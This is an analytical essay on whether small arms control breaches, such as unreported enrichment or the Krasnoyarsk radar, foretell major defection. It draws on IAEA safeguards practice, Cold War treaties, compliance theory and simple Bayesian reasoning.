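# Minor arms control violations as predictors of major defection

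## What counts as a small violation, and what counts as a major defection?

Arms control treaties limit or ban particular weapons. Many also impose lesser duties, such as reporting stocks, admitting inspectors or building radars only in certain places, so that other states can check compliance with the limit or ban. Governments sometimes break these lesser duties, and the other parties then have to work out whether the breach is carelessness, a disagreement over wording, or the first sign that the government intends to abandon the limit or ban itself.

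Two cases from the Korean peninsula show the difficulty. In August 2004, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities, that government scientists had enriched uranium without reporting it. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The scientists had produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). In 1992, IAEA inspectors in North Korea had found that samples of plutonium, the other main bomb material, did not match the history the government had declared. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) warned that the country might hold more plutonium than it had admitted. Both states had broken agreements with the IAEA, but South Korea has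 never built a bomb, while North Korea tested one on 9 October 2006.

### What the treaties forbid, and who judges

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, forbade either country to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could keep interceptors at two sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that the treaty also required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. There they could detect an incoming attack, but could not track missiles across the interior or guide interceptors towards them.

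The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

No outside body ruled on compliance with either treaty. Each government gathered its own evidence, at first with satellites and other remote sensors and later also through data exchanges and inspections, and decided for itself whether the other side was complying. It could raise doubts in a joint commission, which was the Standing Consultative Commission for the ABM Treaty and the Special Verification Commission for the INF Treaty. Most questions raised there were technical, and explanations or small changes of procedure could settle them. If the two sides failed to settle a serious one, either could leave the treaty. Military rivals were always judging each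 other, and Podvig and Woolf treat their verdicts as matters of judgement that politics sometimes influenced.

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire such weapons. Under Article III, these members also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material it has failed to declare. The NPT does not forbid enriching uranium or separating plutonium for peaceful purposes. A missing report can therefore matter more than it seems to, because whether an experiment is lawful may depend on whether the state declared it.

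Ordinary safeguards are strongest at the sites a state has declared. After inspectors discovered undeclared work in some countries in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol. This voluntary agreement gives inspectors more information and wider access, and it covers activities from uranium mining to nuclear waste, including research that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has such a protocol in force. South Korea made its admission in the first declaration its protocol required.

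The IAEA's Secretariat, the professional staff under a Director General, establishes the facts, and its Board of Governors, whose members represent governments, decides how to classify them. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that the agency can judge only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, and that compliance with the NPT as a whole is a question for the treaty's members and the Security Council.

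### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

A safeguards case usually starts with a routine discrepancy. The current edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within a plant's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between the paperwork and what inspectors see or cameras record. An anomaly is more serious, and is defined as an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material, or another problem that keeps the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about the state. Anomalies can include refusing access, tampering with the agency's equipment, or altering a plant's design without telling anyone.

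According to UNIDIR, a discrepancy can also become a possible anomaly if it involves a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The matter then goes to the Director General. At either level, the state first gets a chance to explain.

If the explanation does not satisfy the Secretariat, the Director General can report to the Board, which can make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. Under the standard agreement, the Board may act without showing that a bomb exists if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. It used this clause against North Korea in 1993. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces the wording to negotiators who thought that requiring irrefutable proof would defeat the purpose of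 inspections. In Carlson's reading, the Board still needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not.

The last step is referral to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Council, while under the standard safeguards agreement it "may", and in practice the Board decides whether to report. The agency can suspend technical assistance and ask for equipment back, but it cannot physically stop a state.

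*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) found that no non-compliance case had followed the straight path laid down in the Statute, and that every case had been politically controversial. In 2003 the Secretariat stopped considering itself obliged to use the word "non-compliance" and left that to the Board. The word's absence from a Secretariat report is therefore poor evidence that a breach was trivial.

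UNIDIR lists eight states whose breaches reached the Board. The Board referred Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council for action, sent the cases of Romania and Libya there for information only, and did not refer those of Egypt and South Korea. Carlson counts the first six cases as non-compliance. A base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases, will therefore depend on whether the class includes four, six or eight of these states.

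### Three scales of smallness

People who call a violation small may mean that it involves little material or few weapons, that the broken clause carries little legal weight, or that the military effect is slight.

The amount of material is the easiest factor to measure. The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, it is 25 kg if the uranium is highly enriched (20% or more) and 75 kg if it is less enriched. South Korea's 200 milligrams of uranium had an average enrichment of 10.2% and so contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a three-millionth of the 75 kg threshold. The highest enrichment the experiments achieved was 77%, but the total is less than a millionth of even the 25 kg threshold.

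A single measurement can mislead, though, because a state may remove many small portions that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. The IAEA also watches for this "protracted diversion". The form of the material matters too, since the same weight can leave other states with very different amounts of time to respond. The agency estimates that plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form could be made into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, while the same material in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve. These figures assume that the necessary plants already exist and work.

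Under international law, a serious violation is a "material breach" if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A material breach entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty. Carlson argues that "non-compliance" in the IAEA's Statute must mean a breach of this kind, since nothing less would deserve the Security Council's attention. But the IAEA's own glossary defines non-compliance as any violation by a state of its safeguards obligations, which on its face would include a late report.

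The Board's practice does not settle the argument. In its conclusion on South Korea, the Board called the failure to report "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant, and it made no referral (IAEA, 2004). Yet in 1992 it had referred Romania to the UN Security Council over laboratory-scale work on separating plutonium, done under a government that had since fallen. Both breaches involved tiny amounts, but the Board treated Romania's more formally, even though Romania had reported itself and asked for a special inspection.

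Military effect is harder to judge because it depends on what the violator already has. A few extra missiles would have changed little for the United States or the Soviet Union, which each had thousands of warheads, but 8 kg of plutonium could take a state with no nuclear weapons most of the way to its first. American and Soviet negotiators aimed to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond. A violation was militarily significant if it was large enough to change the military balance if left unanswered. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the Reagan administration, used this standard to defend the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988. He claimed high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not field a meaningful force undetected. Podvig and Woolf add that both governments would still have protested lesser violations.

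The same violation can rank very differently on different scales, as did a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, whose construction the United States detected in the early 1980s. The amount was small, since it was a single installation. The legal breach was plain, because the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, and this one stood far inside. But Podvig and Woolf consider its military significance questionable, because the radar was unsuited to directing a missile defence and the United States would not have needed any countermeasure to offset its benefit.

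Military significance is the best dividing line for prediction, because the question is whether a violation that does little harm now predicts one that will do much more later. A minor violation is therefore a breach of a treaty or safeguards obligation that does not by itself give the violator a significant military advantage. Such a violation can still be a material breach in law.

None of the three scales measures the cause of a breach. *Technology and politics*, a Cold War study of verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts alleged violations largely by cause. Its list has deliberate cheating for military gain at one end, followed by negligence, disputes over what the text means, and evidence that the accuser has misread. In 1975, for example, it emerged that CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered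 destroyed. The samples put the United States in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but did not show that its government wanted such weapons, although an analyst who saw only the toxins could easily have concluded that it did.

### What makes a defection major

A major defection is the abandonment of a treaty's central promise, openly or in secret. The state may build the banned weapon, or it may leave the treaty in order to build it. Leaving for this purpose counts even if it is lawful, as when a member of the NPT gives the required three months' notice so that it can build a bomb.

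| Treaty | Example of a minor violation | Major defection |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | One early-warning radar in a forbidden place | Building a missile defence of the whole country |
| INF Treaty | An error in declared missile numbers | Producing or fielding a force of the banned missiles |
| NPT | Unreported experiments with milligrams of uranium | Running a programme to make a nuclear weapon, or leaving the treaty to make one |

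For the NPT, an unfinished weapons programme counts as a major defection, because a government that orders its scientists to make a bomb has abandoned its promise whether or not they succeed. Research that would only bring a state closer to a bomb does not count without evidence that the state intended to build one. Any tally should separately record whether the state obtained a weapon, because failure, war or a change of policy can stop a serious programme.

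Breakout is the narrower idea of a rapid move from apparent compliance to a banned capability before others can respond. SIPRI's chapter describes a secret form of it, which must be large enough to matter and must stay hidden until the state is ready to use the new capability. These requirements conflict, and the chapter proposes as a working rule that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to keep secret. It ridicules a scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking sheds. The rule is persuasive for superpowers with huge arsenals under constant satellite watch, but it applies poorly to a first nuclear weapon, for which the essential material weighs a few kilograms.

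### An early breach or a glimpse of a hidden programme

A small violation that comes to light may precede a defection, at a time when the government still intends to keep the central promise or has not decided. If large violations can stay hidden, it may instead be the visible part of a defection already under way, as when a stray sample reveals an undeclared plant.

North Korea's samples show that a small violation and a major defection can look alike from outside. In January 1993, the IAEA told the government that it could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The mismatch in the samples was compatible with either amount. Grams would have fitted a modest experiment that the state had failed to report, while several kilograms would have meant that it already had much of the material for a bomb.

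A small violation may come before a state decides to pursue weapons or after it has started a secret programme, and other governments should respond differently in each case. Pressure or an offer may still sway an undecided state, but once a programme is running, the urgent task is to find the rest of it. The timing also affects the statistics. Suppose a state starts secret weapons work and inspectors catch it in a reporting failure five years later. The failure may be excellent evidence of the programme, but it did not predict the decision to start one. An analyst who counts it as a successful forecast will overstate how well small violations predict major defection.

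To distinguish a small violation from a major defection, we need to know when the government decided to defect and compare that date with the dates of the breach and its discovery. Outsiders can rarely see such a decision when it is made. Some governments may never decide at a single moment, and instead spend years gathering the means for a weapon while putting off the choice.

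## Why might a small violation foretell a large one?

A minor violation can warn of a hidden decision to defect only if something connects the two. At least five connections are possible, and the differences between them matter because correcting the small breach would help prevent the large one in some cases but not in others.

### Five possible connections

The simplest explanation is character. A government that breaks a small promise may be willing to break any promise when it suits, and the small breach reveals this before much is at stake. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow, took roughly this view in an essay that the Reagan White House had on file in 1983. He thought the alleged Soviet violations reflected Moscow's "cynical approach", though he also complained that quarrels over legal trivia distracted Americans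 from the state of their own forces. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, concluded from four decades of treaties that some states do sign arms control agreements intending to cheat. If character is the link, we would expect the same government to break other treaties too, and to keep doing so when relations are good. Forcing it to correct one breach would not change its character, and it might only learn to hide the next one better.

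A government might also commit a small breach to find out how others respond. This reasoning goes back to Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose from the consequences. His 1961 article "After Detection—What?", which Roberts summarises, considers an injured country that responds to cheating only by restoring the military balance that existed before the treaty. The cheater then gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter such a cheater, the injured country must be visibly ready to go further, spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms competition. Iklé doubted that democracies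 would manage this for long.

If so much depends on the reaction, a government thinking of defecting has good reason to test it first, and a minor violation lets it do so at little risk. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, describe a possible example. The Soviet Union built several Pechora-type early-warning radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, arguably farther than the ABM Treaty allowed. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to put its next radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report this as speculation, and they add that the United States acted similarly. In the early years of the first SALT agreement, American crews put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them, although the agreement banned deliberate concealment from satellites.

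A state that is testing others should go further after a weak response and retreat after a firm one. It also has less reason than an ordinary cheat to hide its breach, since it learns nothing about how others will react if nobody notices. Of the five connections, this is the one in which a prompt protest is most likely to prevent the major defection. The testing and character explanations can both apply to the same state. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) examines four cases, ranging from German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty to North Korea, and considers both whether the government's character inclined it to cheat and what response it expected.

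Small breaches can also add up. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned of "incremental violations" that could together alter the military balance. A nuclear example is protracted diversion, in which a state that secretly removed 100 grams of plutonium at a time would need 80 removals to collect a significant quantity. The government need not have a plan from the start, because it can drift towards a capability and decide later what to do with it. One would expect such breaches to all contribute to the same capability. Repeated late reports would not fit this pattern, because they don't add up to a weapon. Where breaches do accumulate, stopping them reduces the danger even if nobody knows what the government intended.

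A small violation may be a trace of a larger programme that already exists. North Korea's plutonium samples raised this possibility. If there is such a programme, the state's explanations should fail when inspectors check them, and inspectors should find more traces consistent with the same hidden activity. The state may also refuse access to particular places. Correcting the declaration would remove the clue without stopping the programme.

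Finally, worsening relations may produce both violations, with neither leading to the other. SIPRI noted in the 1980s that verification is a small part of the political relationship between two states, and that shifts elsewhere in that relationship are likely to change attitudes towards verification. For example, Chayes and Chayes describe how officials working under complicated rules develop shortcuts, which nobody minds while relations are good but which lead to friction "when the political atmosphere darkens". Recorded violations can then rise even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

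In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow proposes a shared cause that does not require a quarrel between two particular states. Many governments will keep an agreement as long as enough others do. They cannot observe general compliance directly, so they estimate it from the treaty's record, and a government starts to cheat when its estimate falls below its own threshold. Kaplow tested this idea on data about violations of the nuclear nonproliferation rules and found strong support. A state's small breach may therefore reflect the treaty's record of compliance more than the state's own character. If there is a shared cause of either kind, breaches should cluster in time and involve several parties, and correcting any one of them will do little to reduce the risk of a major defection.

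### The case for duller explanations

All five connections concern meaningful breaches, but Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American scholars of international law, think most breaches are not meaningful. They assume that states generally intend to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove it because there is no sensible way to count acts of compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait while respecting its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how many acts of compliance that makes. They still think the assumption is right for practical work, because governments do not sign treaties that ignore their interests, and once a rule exists, a bureaucracy can follow it more easily than it can keep recalculating whether to.

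Chayes and Chayes hold that wilful breaches are uncommon, and they trace most of the others to three causes. One is unclear treaty text. Washington accused Moscow of violations every year, but they think that, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar, a detached observer could not readily have called these breaches. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took up two or three pages, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was the size of a telephone book, but longer treaties do not remove the problem, because a precise list invites the argument that whatever it omits is allowed.

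States also commit small violations because they lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report how much of these chemicals they used. Most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing a bomb in the atmosphere. Destroying missiles or compiling an inventory, however, takes money and skill. In arms control, lack of capacity can therefore explain many minor violations but hardly any major defections.

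The third cause is delay. START gave the parties seven years to make their reductions, and under any such treaty, an observer who checks compliance only once may mistake a slow start for a refusal.

Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. The average driver on American interstate highways goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police seem comfortable with that as long as speeding stays within acceptable bounds. An officer who stopped every such driver would learn very little about who was going to cause a fatal crash. Chayes and Chayes think the United States treated the Soviet Union in much the same way, tolerating marginal breaches because the basic bargain of the ABM Treaty still held.

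They accept that some states cheat, and they would identify them by repeatedly asking for reasons. A government accused of a breach has to justify its conduct, and other governments examine the justification. If the text was unclear, the parties can clarify it, and if the state lacked money or expertise, they can supply some. An honest state should then return to compliance, while a state that meant to cheat gradually runs out of excuses. Conduct that was ambiguous at first can then become an obvious case of deliberate violation, as they think happened over Krasnoyarsk.

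### The case against trusting a clean record

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt that this proves much, because governments choose which treaties to sign and tend to pick ones they can keep without much effort. They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

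To correct for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to grow as well. With their example figures, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

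Several Cold War agreements look shallow by this measure. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second would have let them increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Other governments can learn little from a state's good record under such terms about how it would behave under a treaty that seriously constrained it.

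Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, as their example of a deep treaty. Cheating was common, and much of it was deliberate. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Neither unclear wording nor lack of capacity explains why a shipyard would build a larger ship than its government had declared. But small breaches are hard to use as a warning here, because other countries committed them too. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons where the treaty allowed 33,000, and an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by as much as the *Atago* did. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty while the United States stayed in, and an observer could not have predicted from excess tonnage alone which of the two would leave.

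Chayes and Chayes think it is sensible to begin with easy terms, since governments can tighten them later. The first ozone agreement, in 1985, required almost nothing, and five years later its members had agreed to phase out the main chemicals. Downs and colleagues reply that most of the cuts came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified, and they cite research suggesting that polluters were already willing to make them.

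The two sides also explain the same success differently. Oil tanker operators ignored limits on dumping oily water at sea for decades, until a 1978 rule required separate ballast tanks and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to how easily port authorities could check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the rule was both easy to check and backed by detention, the case doesn't establish which of the two raised compliance.

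Downs and colleagues are less convincing on treaties that made deep cuts with little provision for punishing violations, such as the INF Treaty and START. They argue that the collapse of the Soviet system makes these agreements look deeper than they were, because the state that would have kept the missiles no longer existed. That may be fair for START, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear.

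Chayes and Chayes disagree with Downs and colleagues mainly about whether treaties need punishments. Their arguments are easier to combine for forecasting. If Chayes and Chayes are right, loyal states commit many minor violations, so a breach is weak evidence of bad intent. A clean record is also weak evidence of good intent if Downs and colleagues are right, because future defectors would keep many promises that are easy to keep. Under either argument, a capable government's failure to perform a clear and easy duty is hard to explain innocently.

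### How far one breach should move an estimate

A little probability theory shows how much these arguments matter. Start with the prior, the probability that a state will defect, as judged before the breach came to light. Expressed as odds, it is the chance that the state will defect divided by the chance that it will not. The breach then changes the odds by a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

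The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the breach is if the state is a future defector than if it is loyal.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of a treaty's members will eventually defect, which makes the prior odds 1 to 9. Suppose also that 80% of future defectors commit a certain breach, such as filing incomplete reports, and that 40% of loyal members do so too. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2. The odds become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%. Now take a breach that 60% of future defectors commit but only 5% of loyal members. The likelihood ratio is 12, the odds become 12 to 9, and the probability rises to 57%. The same results are easier to see as a count of 1,000 imaginary states:

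| Illustrative breach | Committed by future defectors (out of 100) | Committed by loyal members (out of 900) | Share of violators who go on to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common among loyal members | 80 | 360 | 80 of 440, or 18% |
| Rare among loyal members | 60 | 45 | 60 of 105, or 57% |

The second breach is the better warning even though fewer defectors commit it, because only the ratio between the rate among defectors and the rate among loyal parties matters. In practice, differences in the loyal rate often change the probability more. If every future defector committed the first breach, instead of 80%, the probability of defection after it would rise only from 18% to 22%. If 5% of loyal parties committed it, instead of 40%, the probability would rise to 64%. An analyst who studied only the states that built bombs might establish the 80% figure and still not know whether the probability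 was 18% or 64%.

Actual rates are hard to estimate because only eight states have had safeguards breaches that reached the IAEA's Board. Even so, the ratio is high for a breach that only a hidden weapons programme would normally produce, because loyal states have no such programme. Worsening relations tend to lower the ratio, because they make loyal states more careless and their rivals quicker to accuse them.

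Mistaken accusations make suspected violations an even weaker predictor, because an analyst who counts them cannot distinguish a compliant party that was wrongly accused from one that cheated. In 1987 the United States charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing at the time, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that American agencies had split three to three on the question. The estimates of Soviet explosions were too high because they had not properly allowed for the difference in geology between the Soviet and American test sites. Washington withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site.

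Concealment can make a breach useless as a predictor. In the earlier example, 80% of defectors and 40% of loyal members commit the breach. If defectors hide half of theirs and loyal members hide none, other governments will find the breach in 40% of each group. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that a state found in breach is a defector stays at 10%. This is a concern with safeguards because the states that admit small lapses often have little else to hide.

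A rival can also pursue a hostile aim without violating an agreement. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, compared two hypothetical Soviet Unions, one that wanted military superiority over the United States and one that wanted a stable balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. Because Soviet weapons lagged behind American ones at the time, both would have had to replace them and could have offered to give up the old ones under inspection. Averch concluded that American officials would find it difficult to tell the two apart from their negotiating positions, their agreements or the results of inspections. If evidence fits both hypotheses equally well, its likelihood ratio is 1, and collecting more of it does not help distinguish them.

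The same rule applies to good behaviour. Suppose a duty demands so little that 95% of future defectors and 98% of loyal members perform it. A clean record then lowers the probability of defection only from 10% to 9.7%. This example illustrates the objection Downs and colleagues raise.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that an inspection scheme with more ambiguous results can still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that if inspections deter most would-be cheats, the prior falls and a larger share of the remaining irregularities will be innocent.

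### What the United States set out to detect

In 1977 Congress required arms control agreements to allow "adequate verification". The Carter administration took this to mean that the United States should be able to identify significant attempts at evasion in time to respond effectively. Nitze's 1988 definition for the INF Treaty similarly required that the United States be able to detect any militarily significant violation soon enough to deny the violator the benefit.

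Nitze's standard does not depend on forecasting. If a large violation will always be detected in time, it matters much less whether small ones foretold it. At the START hearings in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". This addition makes sense if breaches accumulate or reveal something about intent. It is most useful when a large violation would be quick or easy to hide, because Nitze's condition is then hardest to meet.

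Repeated breaches are stronger evidence when they are independent of one another. If a state commits three different breaches, each with the illustrative likelihood ratio of 2, and they are linked only by the state's intentions, the ratios multiply to 8 and the probability rises from 10% to 47%. But if one incompetent records office caused all three, the second and third add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 18%. Analysts therefore need to know what caused each breach as well as how many there were.

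In March 1993 the US government sent Congress a list of six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty, which Hafemeister reviews. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers outside the repair and elimination sites where the treaty allowed it. The declared data contained errors, two missiles were at a base they should already have left, and for ten days in 1990 Soviet officials refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes the violations mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, though six in a few years could pass for a pattern of the kind Baker had in mind. The Soviet side had itself notified the United States of nearly 200 of the improper missile movements, which a government hiding a force would not do, and by the end of May 1991 it had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

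## Was the Krasnoyarsk radar a step towards a Soviet missile defence?

Soviet crews may have moved INF missiles outside the permitted sites through carelessness, but the radar near Krasnoyarsk was a deliberate violation. The Soviet leadership knew that building the radar, which was more than 80 metres tall, at that site would break the ABM Treaty, and it gave a false account of the radar's purpose for years. The violation did not lead to a missile defence of the whole Soviet Union, as it should have if deliberate minor violations foretell major ones. The Soviet documents that have since come to light give little sign that Moscow had ever decided to build such a defence.

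### Why the radar's position mattered

A nationwide missile defence needs interceptors, launchers, smaller radars to guide the interceptors, and large radars to detect incoming warheads early enough for the rest to work. A government could make and store most of these parts in secret and then deploy them quickly, but not the large radars. The National Institute for Public Policy cites an estimate that each Soviet one took five to seven years to build, in plain view of American satellites. An illegal large radar would therefore give the other side years of notice that a nationwide defence might be coming.

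Both countries still wanted large radars to warn them of an attack, and such radars may also be able to help manage a missile defence. The ABM Treaty tried to separate the two uses by requiring new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. Radars for tracking objects in space could stand anywhere. The United States had asked for the right to approve large radars built for such other purposes, and then only for advance notice of them, but Soviet negotiators refused both.

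American analysts identified the Siberian station in July 1983. In the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), which uses the name of a nearby village, they estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier, so roughly a third to a half of the notice had already gone. The station's location and orientation were both forbidden. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains 1988 instructions for American negotiators, the site lay deep inside the country and its antennas faced northeast, towards a border 4,600 kilometres away.

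### What was it for?

Officials in the US Defense Department suspected that the radar was part of a future nationwide defence. Twenty senators made this argument in a June 1988 letter to President Reagan, printed with Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. They wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar the United States had planned in 1969 for its own nationwide defence. It stood near important Soviet missile bases, which a defence might protect. The Soviets had also given up at least six minutes of warning by building it so far inland, which the senators thought made sense only if the radar had another purpose.

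Besides the radar, defense officials pointed to mobile radar components, launchers that crews could reload quickly, and air-defence missiles that might be able to hit ballistic missiles. They argued that these activities together suggested preparation for a nationwide defence. The accusation was also politically useful. In March 1983, four months before the radar was discovered, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defending American territory. Podvig and Woolf note that a Soviet violation gave the administration an argument against SDI's opponents.

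Many American intelligence analysts thought the radar was meant to fill a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage towards the northeast, rather than for missile defence. Kaplan (1985) reported in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* that US intelligence officials thought Moscow wanted to detect missiles fired from the northern Pacific, where the US Navy had begun to deploy Trident submarines. They suggested that the radar was built inland because a station nearer the coast would have stood on frozen tundra, where maintenance would be very difficult.

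The design fitted this explanation. The antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of the Soviet Union's other early-warning radars, while the radars that managed the permitted defence around Moscow were set at 25 degrees. Kaplan described a classified CIA report from 1984 that concluded the station was not a missile-defence radar. It pointed the wrong way to track intercontinental missiles from the United States, and it had only one face, while Soviet missile-defence radars had four. Its operating frequency also left it vulnerable to the effects of nuclear explosions, a serious weakness for a radar that would have to keep working during a nuclear attack.

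The CIA did not rule out a role for the radar in missile defence. Lawrence Gershwin, its senior officer for strategic weapons, told Congress in 1985 that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that directed interceptors, but that this did not mean Moscow intended to build a nationwide system. The senators had inferred that intention from the radar's capabilities. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, added that analysts disagreed about how suitable the radar was. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Gates also questioned whether a defence that relied on a few large, fixed and vulnerable radars would be worth having.

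Moscow said the station tracked objects in space. Hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union believed this. The American negotiators' instructions list the objections: the antennas aimed at the horizon, the radar could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and it would miss the first orbit of any satellite launched from the main American military site in California. It could have tracked some higher satellites when they happened to cross its field of view, but other Soviet radars did that better. Soviet delegates eventually had to concede in the treaty's consultative commission that the station would be poor at tracking objects in space.

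The false Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking is weak evidence of a plan for a nationwide missile defence. A government with an illegal early-warning radar and a government preparing a nationwide defence would both have needed a lawful purpose for a large radar in central Siberia, and space tracking was the obvious one to claim. The lie was about equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. It was good evidence that Soviet officials knew they had a legal problem, but the angle, direction and frequency of the antennas were much better evidence of the radar's purpose.

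In the late summer of 1987, the Soviet government let three members of the US House of Representatives, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site and film inside the empty buildings. They concluded that the radar was meant for early warning and was ill-suited to managing a missile defence or tracking objects in space. They agreed that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, but thought it was too early in construction to count as a violation yet. The National Institute for Public Policy rightly objects that this would defeat the purpose of the rule. If a radar became illegal only once it worked, the other side would lose the years of notice that the rule was supposed to give.

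### The quarrel over Thule and Fylingdales

The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission within months of its discovery. The Soviet delegates replied that it was for space tracking and that nobody could judge it before it was switched on. By July 1988 American delegates had raised it there eight times. The National Institute for Public Policy regards these talks as largely a formality, because neither delegation had the authority to depart from its government's position. Podvig and Woolf see more value in them, because they helped give both governments the same understanding of the facts. Later negotiators could then argue about the remedy without also disputing where the radar stood or which way it faced.

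From 1985 Soviet officials also made a countercharge against the United States, which was replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large modern ones. Neither site was on the edge of American territory. The Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at both sites.

The United States replied that the treaty restricted only radars that a party deployed "in the future", meaning after 1972. Both stations were older, and the treaty did not forbid modernising them. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. It was still weaker than the American complaint, because the danger came from radars that looked across a country's interior, and Greenland and Yorkshire are nowhere near the American interior.

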